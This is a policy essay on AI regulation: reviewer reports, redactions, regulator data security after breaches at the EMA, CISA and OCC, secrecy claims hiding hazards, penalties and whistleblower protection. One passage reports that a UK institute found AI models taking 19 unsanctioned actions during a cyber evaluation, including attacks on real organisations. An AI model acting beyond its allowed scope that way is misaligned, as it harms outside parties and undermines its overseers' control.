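The reviewer should send the full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. Otherwise the developer has a chance to remove serious problems from the report before the regulator sees it. If a reviewer finds falsified test results, an unreported incident or an immediate danger to the public, the law should require the reviewer to warn the regulator within a day or two, without waiting for the annual report or notifying the developer.

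The regulator should also hear when a review goes wrong. American public companies must promptly disclose that they have changed auditors and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. Likewise, an AI developer that dismisses its reviewer, or a reviewer who resigns, should have to tell the regulator why. A reviewer who asks for records and doesn't get them should have to report that too.

Employees may speak less freely if everything they tell a reviewer goes to the regulator. The reviewer could therefore leave interviewees' names out of its report unless they appear to have broken the law. This would protect candid employees while still informing the regulator of the problems they describe.

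### A statement on the redactions

METR's one-sentence redaction statements are a good model for a legal duty, but the reviewer decides what is important enough to mention. In the four-company pilot, METR noted a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not specifically note the removal of some interesting supporting details. A law should instead require the reviewer to answer fixed questions about the developer's report: whether each redaction meets the legal test, whether the hidden passages change the conclusion about risk, and whether the developer left out other evidence that would change it.

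A statement about Larkspur 3 might read:

> We read the full report and the logs of all the biology tests the developer gave us. The developer redacted 14 passages. Twelve meet the legal test, and we have told the regulator why the other two do not. The redacted passages do not change our view of the risk. However, the report omits an earlier test result, and because of that result we consider the model closer to the danger threshold than the public version suggests. We relied on the developer's assurance that no other test runs exist.

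The reviewer should check this statement against the final public version, because developers revise their reports in response to criticism. In May 2026, METR published two reviews of the same section of an Anthropic report, one of the existing text and one that anticipated changes. It promised another review if the final changes affected its opinions (METR, 2026).

A developer might object that such a statement would alarm people without letting them judge the hidden evidence. The developer can usually address this concern by publishing a summary of that evidence, and will have a strong incentive to do so before the reviewer signs the statement.

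## Keeping reports from leaking once the regulator has them

Once reviewers send in their full findings and inspectors add their own notes, the regulator holds the secrets of several competing developers in one place. Developers can fairly object that these records may leak. Hackers have broken into drug, chemical and bank regulators since 2020, and the damage depended largely on what each agency had kept and where.

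### How compelled secrets escape

Nobody publishes a count of the company secrets that governments lose, and any count would miss undetected thefts. The known cases suggest that hacking exposes the most material at once, but public records requests, staff and sharing between agencies also carry some risk.

Officials can withhold trade secrets when they answer a records request, so these requests mostly cause leaks when somebody redacts a document badly. Bad redaction can also leak secrets when an agency publishes documents on its own initiative, as a drug company alleged happened when the FDA published its rejection letters.

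Staff leaks can be corrupt or careless. A New York Fed employee sent confidential bank documents to a former colleague at Goldman Sachs. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau disclosed that an employee had sent confidential records to a personal email account. The bureau's inspector general later found that it still lacked proper controls on who could open confidential supervisory information, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), which four financial trade groups signed.

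Sharing a file exposes it to another organisation's staff, contractors and security flaws. Hackers can also enter through a partner's systems. According to Gizmodo, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that Chinese spies reached the European Medicines Agency (EMA) through a German university.

### Breaches at three regulators

In December 2020, while the EMA was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, it disclosed a separate intrusion. *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021) reports that the hackers had reached documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. De Volkskrant attributed this attack to Russian hackers and said they had exploited flaws in the agency's two-step login and had access for more than a month. They seemed most interested in where the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine was going and how much each buyer had ordered. The EMA had not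 publicly named a culprit.

More than 40 megabytes of files from the vaccine review then appeared on the dark web, and anonymous senders emailed copies to journalists and academics. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), a *BMJ* article, discusses what the files showed about the instability of mRNA, the vaccine's active ingredient. The public had a reasonable interest in knowing about that instability.

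The approvals stayed on schedule, but the EMA found that the hackers had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it. After a closer look, it concluded that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had selected messages from different users, combined screenshots from several mailboxes and added titles, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

An AI regulator could face a similar problem if hackers published its staff's private doubts about a model under a misleading title. It might have to release more confidential emails to correct the story. It would be in a stronger position if it had already published its own account of the safety question.

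The second breach was of an online portal run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where plants that held dangerous chemicals filed their security plans. On January 26, 2024, CISA found that an intruder had planted a malicious program on a device that connected the portal to the internet. The intrusion had begun three days earlier. The portal held details of each plant's chemicals, weak points, barriers and alarms, along with personal information about people CISA had checked for links to terrorism, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*.

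CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the device or copied any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. This is the most encouraging of the three cases, because the agency's precautions seem to have worked after its outer defences failed.

CISA was slower to tell the people affected. CISA (2024) dated its letter to the plants June 20, almost five months after the intrusion. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* notes that officials had been confirming the breach to journalists since March. CISA had never collected contact details for the people it had checked, so it asked the plants to tell them. Collecting less information reduces what a thief can take, but it can also make it harder to notify people after a breach.

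CISA offered identity protection to people whose details the plants had submitted between December 2015 and July 2023, when Congress let the programme's legal authority expire. At the time of the attack six months later, CISA still held more than seven years of personal data from the programme.

The breach at the OCC, which supervises more than 1,000 American banks, lasted much longer. According to SIFMA, hackers probably had access to about 148,000 emails, starting around May 2023. The OCC learned of the breach about 21 months later, on February 11, 2025, when Microsoft noticed an account with administrative privileges behaving oddly, as the OCC (2025) explained in a letter to bank chief executives.

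On February 26 the OCC (2025) announced that the incident had affected a limited number of accounts and that there was no sign of impact on the financial sector. In April it told Congress that it was a major incident. The stolen emails and attachments included information that banks had provided for supervision, some of it highly sensitive. Email is a poor place for such material because every attachment is another copy that may sit in a mailbox for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

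*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. S&P Global Market Intelligence writes that Bank of America reportedly did the same, and that banks could still use paper or flash drives, though less efficiently. SIFMA complained that some examiners still expected sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating. It added that the OCC gives banks 36 hours to report a serious security incident of their own.

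The banks had a legal duty to cooperate with the OCC and still restricted what they sent. AI developers would probably do the same after a leak, so poor security could leave a regulator with less evidence long after it had repaired the flaw. In July 2026 the OCC and the two other federal bank regulators promised to notify affected banks within 72 hours of determining that a material breach had probably occurred and which banks it affected. An AI law should require the regulator to give developers the same notice.

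### Attacks near AI regulators in 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known breach of an AI regulator or government testing institute that exposed developers' confidential reports. But hackers have come fairly close. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, suffered two significant attacks that year.

In the first attack, hackers stole data from websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients, 42 of them within the Commission. An extortion group published about 92 gigabytes of it in March, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. The Commission detected the second attack on October 22. It disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, and the hackers reportedly used a publicly available AI hacking tool (Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026)). The Commission later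 warned users of its EU Academy website that their data had leaked (ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026)).

Neither attack is known to have reached the AI Office's files on frontier models. But the OCC breach took almost two years to come to light, and the AI Office has not held such files for much longer than that. Sharing the files safely will also be difficult, because EU institutions have no common way to exchange sensitive and classified documents, according to an internal presentation described in The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows* (2026).

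Testing institutes also run models that can hack, which puts the reports they hold at further risk. Britain's AI Security Institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during a cybersecurity evaluation, including attacks on real people and organisations (Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). The institute was not aware of any real-world harm, and nobody has suggested that the models took developers' files. But a model that can attack outside organisations might also find confidential reports on the institute's own network. The institute should keep those reports on computers that are not connected to the ones it uses for tests.

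### Penalties, exemptions and notice

The Trade Secrets Act covers trade secrets and various other kinds of confidential business information. A federal official who reveals such information without legal authority can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must be dismissed. Prosecutions are rare, so the threat of dismissal probably matters more. The act does not apply to state officials. SB 53 limits who may see internal-use summaries, but it sets no penalty of its own for leaking them.

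A state AI law could copy the federal penalty, but it should exempt an official who publishes a warning in good faith under the law's emergency power, even if a court later decides that the danger was not serious enough. Otherwise a cautious official might withhold a warning for fear of being penalized.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from release. For decades, most courts treated information a company had been compelled to provide as confidential only if there was evidence that releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for each shop's food stamp sales. The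 Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

Three justices would have kept a requirement to show genuine harm. A 2016 amendment to the act may partly restore that requirement, since it lets agencies withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about how much this condition adds.

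An embarrassing safety result would probably meet the *Argus Leader* test if a frontier developer never published it and obtained a promise of confidentiality before handing it over. Federal records requests therefore pose little danger to real secrets. The greater danger is that the exemption will also cover hazard information. A federal AI law should say that Exemption 4 does not apply to the facts developers must publish.

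A company also normally gets a warning before a federal agency releases its information. An executive order that President Reagan signed in 1987 generally requires the agency to tell the company when someone requests the information, consider the company's objections and explain in writing any decision to release it anyway. The company can then ask a court to stop the release. The Supreme Court allowed such lawsuits in *Chrysler v. Brown* in 1979, after Chrysler objected to the release of reports on its workforce. The Court held that neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company a right to sue, but that a judge can review the agency's decision under general administrative law.

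These protections only restrain people who follow the law or fear punishment. They would not have prevented any of the three hacks.

### How EPA handles confidential files

EPA's handling of confidential chemical files is a better guide to everyday security. It keeps paper files in locked storage and electronic ones on a network separate from its ordinary office systems. Staff must learn the security rules and be authorised before they can use the files. These precautions are inexpensive, and they would have kept the most sensitive bank documents out of the OCC's mailboxes.

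EPA also has a sensible way to let another body read the files. In 2024 GAO wanted to examine how EPA reviewed new chemicals and asked for the submissions companies had made since October 2021. EPA's *Disclosure of Information Potentially Containing Confidential Business Information* (2024), a public notice, gave the companies at least ten business days' warning. GAO staff would read the files through temporary remote access to EPA's secure network, and EPA did not expect to hand over any documents. When the review ended, GAO would have to destroy or return anything confidential it had obtained. GAO staff who leaked it could face charges under the Trade Secrets Act.

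GAO had not yet decided which submissions it needed, so a company could not learn from the notice whether anyone would read its files. But a general notice at least does not alert a company that an auditor is interested in its files.

A network that allows remote access is not truly offline, and someone who stole an auditor's login might be able to read the same files as the auditor. That is a reasonable risk for most chemical submissions, but an AI regulator should store working attack prompts and instructions for making weapons on computers with no outside connection, in a locked room that visiting officials have to enter in person.

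### What an AI regulator should hold

The regulator can reduce the risk from breaches by collecting less, making fewer copies and deleting them sooner. Suppose each organisation that holds a full report has a 2% chance of a serious breach every year, and that breaches are independent. If the regulator alone keeps the report for five years, the chance of a breach in that time is about 10%. If five organisations each keep a copy for five years, the chance of at least one breach is about 40%. If only two hold copies and both delete them after a year, it is about 4%. The 2% figure is invented for illustration, and real breaches are not independent, since agencies often use the same software.

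A regulator can most easily limit what it collects when the information is about methods. If it has a question about the data mixture, for example, an inspector can read the exact figures at the developer's office and record only the conclusion. A hacker who later broke into the regulator's systems would learn that the inspector found no dangerous biological material in the data, which is of little use to a competitor.

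Reading documents at the developer's office also keeps them out of reach of federal records requests. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that a document does not become an agency record just because the agency has a right to obtain it. This protects trade secrets, but it could let a regulator avoid scrutiny by not copying awkward documents. Inspectors should therefore have to write down which documents they read and what they concluded.

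The regulator can also split the files it does hold. For instance, the main report on a safeguard failure could refer to each successful attack prompt by number, while the prompts themselves stayed on the offline computer. Someone who stole the report would learn how often the safeguard failed but not how to defeat it. Replacing the developer's name with a code would help less, since competitors could often guess which developer it was.

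The statute must clearly authorize deletion, because public records laws often require agencies to keep documents. The regulator should also wait until any investigation, appeal or lawsuit has ended before deleting anything. The table shows one way the regulator might divide the material behind the report on Larkspur 3, the imaginary model.

| Material | Where the full version stays | What the regulator keeps | When the regulator deletes it |
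|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and incident accounts | Regulator and developer | Everything | Never, because later regulators will need to compare models |
| Attack prompts and harmful answers | Regulator's offline computer and developer | Encrypted copies | When no open case or planned test needs them |
| Complete test logs | Developer | A fingerprint of each log, and copies of suspicious passages | Passages: five years after the case closes |
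| Training techniques and data mixture | Developer | The inspector's conclusions | Any copied passage: when the case closes |
| Security of model weights | Developer | Serious findings and whether the developer has fixed them | Technical details: once an inspector confirms the repair |

### When the developer keeps the evidence

One drawback of leaving files with the developer is that its security may be no better than the regulator's. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) records that hackers stole source code and internal repositories from Mistral, the French AI company, and threatened to leak them. But a developer already has to hold its own secrets, so inspecting them there does not create another target, and a theft exposes one company's secrets instead of every company's.

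A more serious problem is that the developer gains control over the evidence. A banking industry proposal, SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), recommends that examiners view most sensitive files on systems the bank controls, by screen-sharing, or in person. Much of this is reasonable, but the proposal also recommends that banks share some information only in conversation, and that their most sensitive cybersecurity data, including the results of simulated attacks, "should not be shared externally". An AI regulator that accepted a rule like this could not see the best evidence of whether a model's safeguards work.

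The bank regulators kept more power for themselves. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) lets a bank identify documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and detailed results of simulated attacks. Examiners discuss the bank's choices with it, decide whether they agree, and may then review the documents on site or accept summaries. If they later need a copy for the official record, they can take one with their superiors' approval. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) emphasises that the regulators keep access to the information throughout the examination. AI inspectors need the same right to take copies, especially if they suspect someone has falsified a record.

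A viewing system run by the developer can also log every page an inspector opens. SIFMA considers this a security benefit, but the log would help the developer prepare its answers. It would be better for inspectors to search a complete copy of the records on the regulator's own computer, kept in a locked room at the developer's office. The regulator would then control the activity log, and the secrets would stay on site.

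Someone at the developer might still alter the original records before the inspector arrives. A digital fingerprint sent to the regulator can expose this. Suppose the Larkspur developer runs virology tests on Monday and Tuesday, with scores of 72% and 61%. Its software computes a fingerprint of Monday's log and writes it at the top of Tuesday's. On Tuesday evening, the software computes a fingerprint of Tuesday's whole log, including that first line, and sends it to the regulator.

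If the developer deletes Monday's log, Tuesday's will still contain the fingerprint of the missing file. If it removes that fingerprint too, Tuesday's log will no longer match the fingerprint the regulator holds. As with reports, adding random characters to each log would stop a hacker who stole the fingerprints from using them to confirm guesses about the logs' contents.

A fingerprint can't show whether the developer falsified a log when creating it, and it doesn't cover tests run outside the logging system. Inspectors would have to look for these problems in other ways, for example by comparing the logs with records of computer use and interviewing staff. In the EMA leak, fingerprints could have shown that documents had been altered, but not that the hackers had arranged authentic emails misleadingly.

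A fingerprint also cannot restore a file that the developer has lost. For the most important logs, the law could require an encrypted backup held by an independent custodian. Software can split the encryption key into three parts, so that any two open the backup and one alone reveals nothing. The developer, the regulator and a court could each hold one part. The regulator could then open the backup with the court's agreement even if the developer refused, and a hacker who stole only the regulator's part could not read the backup.

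Requiring backups of every minor record would be excessive, so the law also needs a consequence for losing a record. If a developer can't produce a log whose fingerprint it has lodged, the regulator could presume that the log contained evidence of danger. In the Larkspur example, the regulator would treat the model as having crossed the 70% threshold until the developer repeated the test in front of an inspector.

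## Recognising and deterring secrecy claims that hide hazards

Digital fingerprints can show that a developer deleted a test log, but not that it redacted a passage to avoid bad publicity. Proving that motive usually takes an internal document or an admission. Regulators rarely get either, though Congress obtained both after an explosion at a chemical plant.

### Bayer's security claim

On August 28, 2008, a runaway reaction burst a tank at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. Another tank about 80 feet away survived. It held nearly seven tons of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, planned a public meeting on its findings so far.

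In February 2009, right after the board told Bayer about the meeting, the company claimed that about 2,000 pages it had already given investigators were "sensitive security information". Bayer relied on a 2002 law meant to protect ports, which also covered factories on navigable rivers. The board could still read the pages, but staff who published protected information could lose their jobs. The board therefore cancelled the meeting, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* explains. It didn't hold the meeting until late April.

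Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, testified before Congress that month (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion*, 2012). He said the company had legitimate security concerns, but admitted that it had also wanted to limit negative publicity and avoid public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate. He confirmed that the only specific reason for secrecy in a January 13 company presentation was that the board might use the information to recommend reducing or eliminating the stockpile. He said the company had not discussed national security before then because "we didn't really understand it".

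The hearing also established that Bayer had claimed far too much. The company's outside lawyers eventually upheld the security label on 12% of the documents they reviewed. Even that figure may be too high, because the Coast Guard, which administers the law, had not checked any of them. One of the lawyers had written to federal workplace safety officials, urging them to take a "liberal" approach and strike out every reference to equipment involving methyl isocyanate or chlorine. When congressmen showed the letter to a Coast Guard admiral, he saw no connection with transport security.

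Other accusations against Bayer remain disputed. The committee's Democratic majority concluded that the company had run a "campaign of secrecy" that included failing for hours to tell emergency services what was burning. Bayer blamed an overwhelmed security guard, and Buckner testified that the security law had nothing to do with what happened that night. But the guard repeatedly told dispatchers that he wasn't allowed to say more, so somebody had probably given him instructions.

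The security law encouraged companies to claim too much secrecy. A company that failed to label sensitive information could face a civil penalty, but the admiral didn't know of any penalty for labelling too much. The dispute also took up investigators' time at an agency with 37 staff and delayed their work on another fatal explosion, at a sugar refinery in Georgia.

In October 2009 Congress amended the law to ban using the security label to prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of law. SB 53 requires redactions to be "necessary" but has no such ban. Adding one would leave less room for argument.

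### The missing list in Ohio

On June 28, 2014, a fire broke out at a gas well in Monroe County, Ohio, where Halliburton was fracking for the energy company Statoil. The fire involved more than 25,000 gallons of chemicals, fuel and other products, and contaminated water ran into a creek that feeds the Ohio River. Officials estimated that 70,000 fish died.

Halliburton had given responders a list of chemicals that left out the ingredients it considered trade secrets. Mother Jones' *Halliburton Fracking Spill Mystery* (2014) reports that the company disclosed those ingredients to firefighters and the head of Ohio's oil and gas division within two days. The federal and state environmental agencies, which were testing the water, did not get them until July 3, five days after the fire. Halliburton said it would have provided the list earlier if the agencies had asked, but Ohio's environmental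 agency said responders had asked for a complete list just after the spill.

Ohio law made this kind of delay likely. In an emergency, only responders and the oil and gas chief were entitled to know a company's secret ingredients, and they could not share them even with environmental or health officials. *Statoil Eisenbarth Well Response* (Justice, 2014), the official log, shows that the oil and gas division joined the response's command group on June 30. So for up to three days, people who needed the list were apparently working alongside a division whose chief already had it. Earthjustice's *The Fracking Trade-Off* leaves open whether the law stopped the division from sharing the list or the division chose not to.

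Nobody has shown that Halliburton's trade secret claim was false, or that an earlier list would have saved the fish. Officials found dead fish within a day of the fire. When the environmental agencies got the ingredients, they concluded that their existing tests would be enough, with a small change in how the laboratory reported results. But they had spent five days without knowing this, and the creek joins the river 1.7 miles above a public water intake. Halliburton had named the main ingredient of another product from the start, so officials realised by the second day that no standard test existed for it, and they got an industry method to a laboratory.

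### Test results for plastic containers

Inhance, a Texas company, treats plastic containers with fluorine so that fuel and pesticides don't seep through the walls. The process can create PFAS. Inhance says it treats more than 100 million containers a year, while *EPA Conceals PFAS Health Info as Trade Secret* (2024), by PEER, a group that represents environmental whistleblowers, puts the figure at 200 million. PEER and the Center for Environmental Health asked EPA for Inhance's test data in January 2023. Over the next year, EPA released hundreds of documents, most with the PFAS levels blacked out, according to the two groups' complaint.

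In December 2023 EPA found that PFAS from the process posed an unreasonable risk and ordered Inhance to stop producing them. A federal appeals court cancelled the orders the following March, without finding that the containers were safe. It ruled that EPA had used a power that covers only new uses of chemicals, and Inhance had been treating containers for decades.

The groups sued for the data in February 2024. EPA then asked Inhance to justify its secrecy claims for 262 documents, and the company narrowed its claims on 66 of them. In February 2025 EPA agreed to protect the details of the process, the testing procedures and the customers' names, but decided to release test results from about 217 documents. It reasoned that the results alone would reveal little to competitors, and noted that it had already published similar tests of Inhance's products.

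Inhance sued to stop the release in April 2025. The filing automatically kept the results confidential while the court considered the case, and no ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. In its complaint, Inhance argues that competitors could use the data to develop rival technology, because the tests show how much PFAS forms under different treatment conditions. That concern is reasonable if a table lists each result beside the temperature and pressure that produced it, but much weaker if EPA removes those settings, as its decision to protect process information suggests it would.

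Inhance also argues that its tests were not health and safety studies because they measured only the amount of PFAS in the containers, not the effects on health. The two groups reply that EPA's regulations count assessments of human exposure as health and safety studies. An AI developer could make the same argument as Inhance about a safeguard's failure rate, which measures how often the model gives harmful answers, not whether anyone was hurt. A law that explicitly requires developers to publish failure rates would prevent this dispute.

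None of this proves that Inhance acted in bad faith. The company had paid for the research, and it says the results helped it reduce PFAS. Still, EPA took more than two years to decide that the public could see the figures, and the lawsuit then added to the delay.

### Hazard reports that EPA didn't publish

Companies must tell EPA when they learn of evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The agency posted 481 of these reports in its public database in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From January 2019 it received at least 1,240 more but posted only one, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). The reports described serious harms, including cancer and brain damage.

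EPA acknowledged that it had stopped posting the reports and blamed a lack of staff and money. Two of its scientists, speaking anonymously, made the more serious allegations that the reports were hard even for EPA's own risk assessors to find and that staff generally didn't evaluate them. EPA denied this. It admitted prioritising an online tool that lets companies track their applications, but denied moving money to it specifically from the hazard reports. An Earthjustice lawyer suspected pressure from industry, but The Intercept gives no direct evidence of it.

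The public lost access to these reports even where companies had made no secrecy claim. EPA described posting as "a very manual process", so its explanation is believable, but an agency can always run short of staff. A law could require developers to file a public version in a format that the regulator's website posts automatically after a fixed period, unless an official gives a reason to withhold it.

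SB 53 could hide a similar backlog. California's annual summary must cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has "reviewed" since the previous summary. If the office falls behind, it can leave out the incidents it hasn't reviewed, and readers might think there had been fewer. The summary should also give the number of reports received, the number reviewed and the age of the oldest unreviewed report.

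Publication doesn't guarantee action either. DuPont sent EPA 16 reports about GenX, a type of PFAS, between 2006 and 2013, and the reports were in the public database. EPA still didn't publish a final assessment of GenX's toxicity until October 2021, after the chemical had reached the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

### Signs of abuse

The Bayer and Inhance cases suggest five signs that a regulator could use to decide which claims to examine first. Each sign could also have an innocent explanation.

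| Sign | Example | How it might appear in an AI report | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim covers results, not methods | Inhance's PFAS levels | The developer describes a safeguard but removes its failure rate | The result would reveal a method or help attackers |
| The reason changes when someone challenges it | Bayer cited security, then admitted that it also wanted to avoid publicity | A "trade secret" becomes a "public safety" concern after a reviewer objects | Both reasons applied from the start |
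| The information is already public | EPA had published similar tests of Inhance's products | The developer redacts a score that appears in its own research paper | The redacted version is more detailed |
| The claim covers everything | Bayer's lawyers upheld only 12% of its security labels | Every page of an incident report carries the same label | Staff had no time to sort an urgent report |
| The claim comes only after an incident | Bayer labelled pages that investigators already had | The developer stops publishing a figure that it gave for earlier models | The incident exposed a flaw that is still open |

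Outsiders can often tell from the redacted report alone that a developer has redacted results, claimed secrecy for public information or made a blanket claim. To spot the other two signs, the regulator needs a dated record of each claim and the reason the developer first gave. It should also compare each report with earlier ones, because a developer can leave out a figure without redacting anything, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its measure of interest-rate risk.

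A regulator shouldn't become suspicious just because a company narrows a secrecy claim. Inhance may have claimed too much secrecy for those 66 documents, but it corrected its claims when EPA asked for reasons, and punishing that would encourage companies to keep defending bad claims. Developers will also learn which signs attract scrutiny, so the regulator still needs to review some claims at random.

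### Certification, fines and loss of protection

Buckner testified that Bayer had let outside lawyers decide which documents were sensitive, and that he had never seen the letter urging a liberal approach. That makes it hard to hold any one person responsible. A signed certification would help if it required the executive signing it to confirm that they had read each redacted passage and the reason for withholding it.

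The executive could also certify that the company would have redacted the passage even if the result had been good. This would be more useful than certifying that the company's motives are proper, because motives are often mixed, as Bayer's were. The regulator can also partly check it. For example, if the developer of Larkspur 3, the imaginary model, published its safeguard failure rate when it was 1% and redacted it as a trade secret when it reached 8%, the certification is probably false.

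Fines should distinguish frivolous claims from false ones. A claim is frivolous if no reasonable person could think it met the legal test, such as a trade secret claim for a figure on the developer's own website. The regulator can prove a claim is frivolous from documents alone. A claim is false if the company knew that the facts it gave were wrong. That knowledge is harder to prove, but a false claim deserves a much larger fine. If a claim is arguable but weak, the regulator should reject it without a fine, because otherwise developers might publish real secrets or dangerous details out of caution.

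Losing protection for the redacted passage isn't much of a punishment, because the developer had no right to hide it. The law could also cancel protection for the rest of the report, but that would destroy real trade secrets because of an unrelated lie, and the developer might have a good takings claim.

A better penalty would be to require the developer to get the regulator's approval before publishing a redacted report, for example for the next two years. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, so waiting for approval could delay a launch, which may worry a developer more than a fine. The regulator would need a firm deadline, such as ten working days, so that it couldn't hold up a release indefinitely.

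### Automatic release in an emergency

A company has less reason to make a doubtful secrecy claim if the claim lapses when people most urgently need the information. Ohio had an emergency exception, but it covered too few people and stopped them from sharing what they learned.

SB 53 has a similar weakness. A developer has 24 hours to warn of an imminent danger, but it only has to tell one appropriate authority, and the law doesn't specify what the warning must reveal. A developer could report a cyberattack on hospitals to the police without informing the state's emergency office or the agency that protects those hospitals. The emergency office also has no duty to pass on the incident reports it receives.

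An AI law could suspend developers' secrecy claims among all the agencies responding to an emergency, and let them share whatever another organisation needs to protect people. The agencies would still have to keep attack prompts away from anyone who didn't need them. Afterwards, the developer could ask recipients to return or delete its trade secrets.

### What a $1 million penalty deters

Suppose a large developer hides a bad test result behind a false trade secret claim, and the state has a 10% chance of discovering and proving it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than two hours.

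Suppose publishing the result would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales, or 2% of its revenue. To remove the financial incentive to hide it, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million divided by the chance of detection. That is $100 million if the chance is 10%, and $20 million if it is 50%. The table shows the effect of changing the penalty, the chance of detection or both.

| Rule | Chance of detection | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty |
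|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's current cap | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Current cap, better detection | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 3% of revenue | 10% | $15 million | $1.5 million |
| 3% of revenue, better detection | 50% | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| Three times the gain, better detection | 50% | $30 million | $15 million |

Only under the last rule would the developer in this example expect to lose money by hiding the result. Under SB 53's cap, it would pay only $1 million in fines even if it were certain to be caught. A penalty based on the gain fits the problem best, but a court may struggle to estimate how many sales a hidden test result saved. The law could therefore set the maximum fine at 3% of revenue or three times the gain, whichever is higher.

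This calculation leaves out some factors. A developer whose lie becomes public may lose customers and face private lawsuits over any harm, and many executives would not lie even if lying were profitable. The state might also prove more than one violation, such as a non-compliant document and a misleading statement. But courts often impose less than the maximum penalty, and under SB 53 the amount depends on the violation's severity.

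Better detection also gives the public the hidden information. If the regulator reviewed every redaction in the fields that describe hazards, it could probably catch well over 10% of false secrecy claims there. Reviewing redactions can't catch a result the developer leaves out. The state is more likely to learn about that from somebody inside the company.

### Protecting people who report false claims

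An employee who gives a regulator the full version of a redacted page could be sued for taking a trade secret. But under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)), people are not liable under federal or state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a court filing under seal. An engineer who thought Larkspur 3's developer had falsely redacted a test result could therefore show the full page to the state Attorney General.

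Employers must mention this immunity in new confidentiality agreements with staff, contractors and consultants, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from a person it failed to notify.

The immunity protects people from trade secret claims, but it doesn't stop an employer from firing them, and it doesn't clearly prevent a lawsuit for breach of contract. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover someone who reports a serious danger that no law forbids. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

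California's SB 53 fills some of these gaps. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Because the act requires redactions to be "necessary", an employee with reasonable cause to think that one isn't can probably report it as a violation.

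If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

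But "covered employee" means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably excludes many of the lawyers and communications staff who prepare redactions, although they are most likely to hear that the real reason for a redaction is to avoid bad publicity. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, and New York and Illinois also have general whistleblower laws. An AI law should still cover everyone who works on a safety report, including contractors, because people are more likely to speak up if they don't need a lawyer to tell them whether they are protected.

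The law could also reward whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career. Larger penalties would therefore also allow larger rewards for good information.

Whistleblowers also need someone to report to when the regulator is at fault. The EPA scientists who described the unpublished hazard reports stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. An AI law should let the regulator's staff and developers' employees take confidential evidence to a legislative committee or an independent inspector general with the power to demand the regulator's files.
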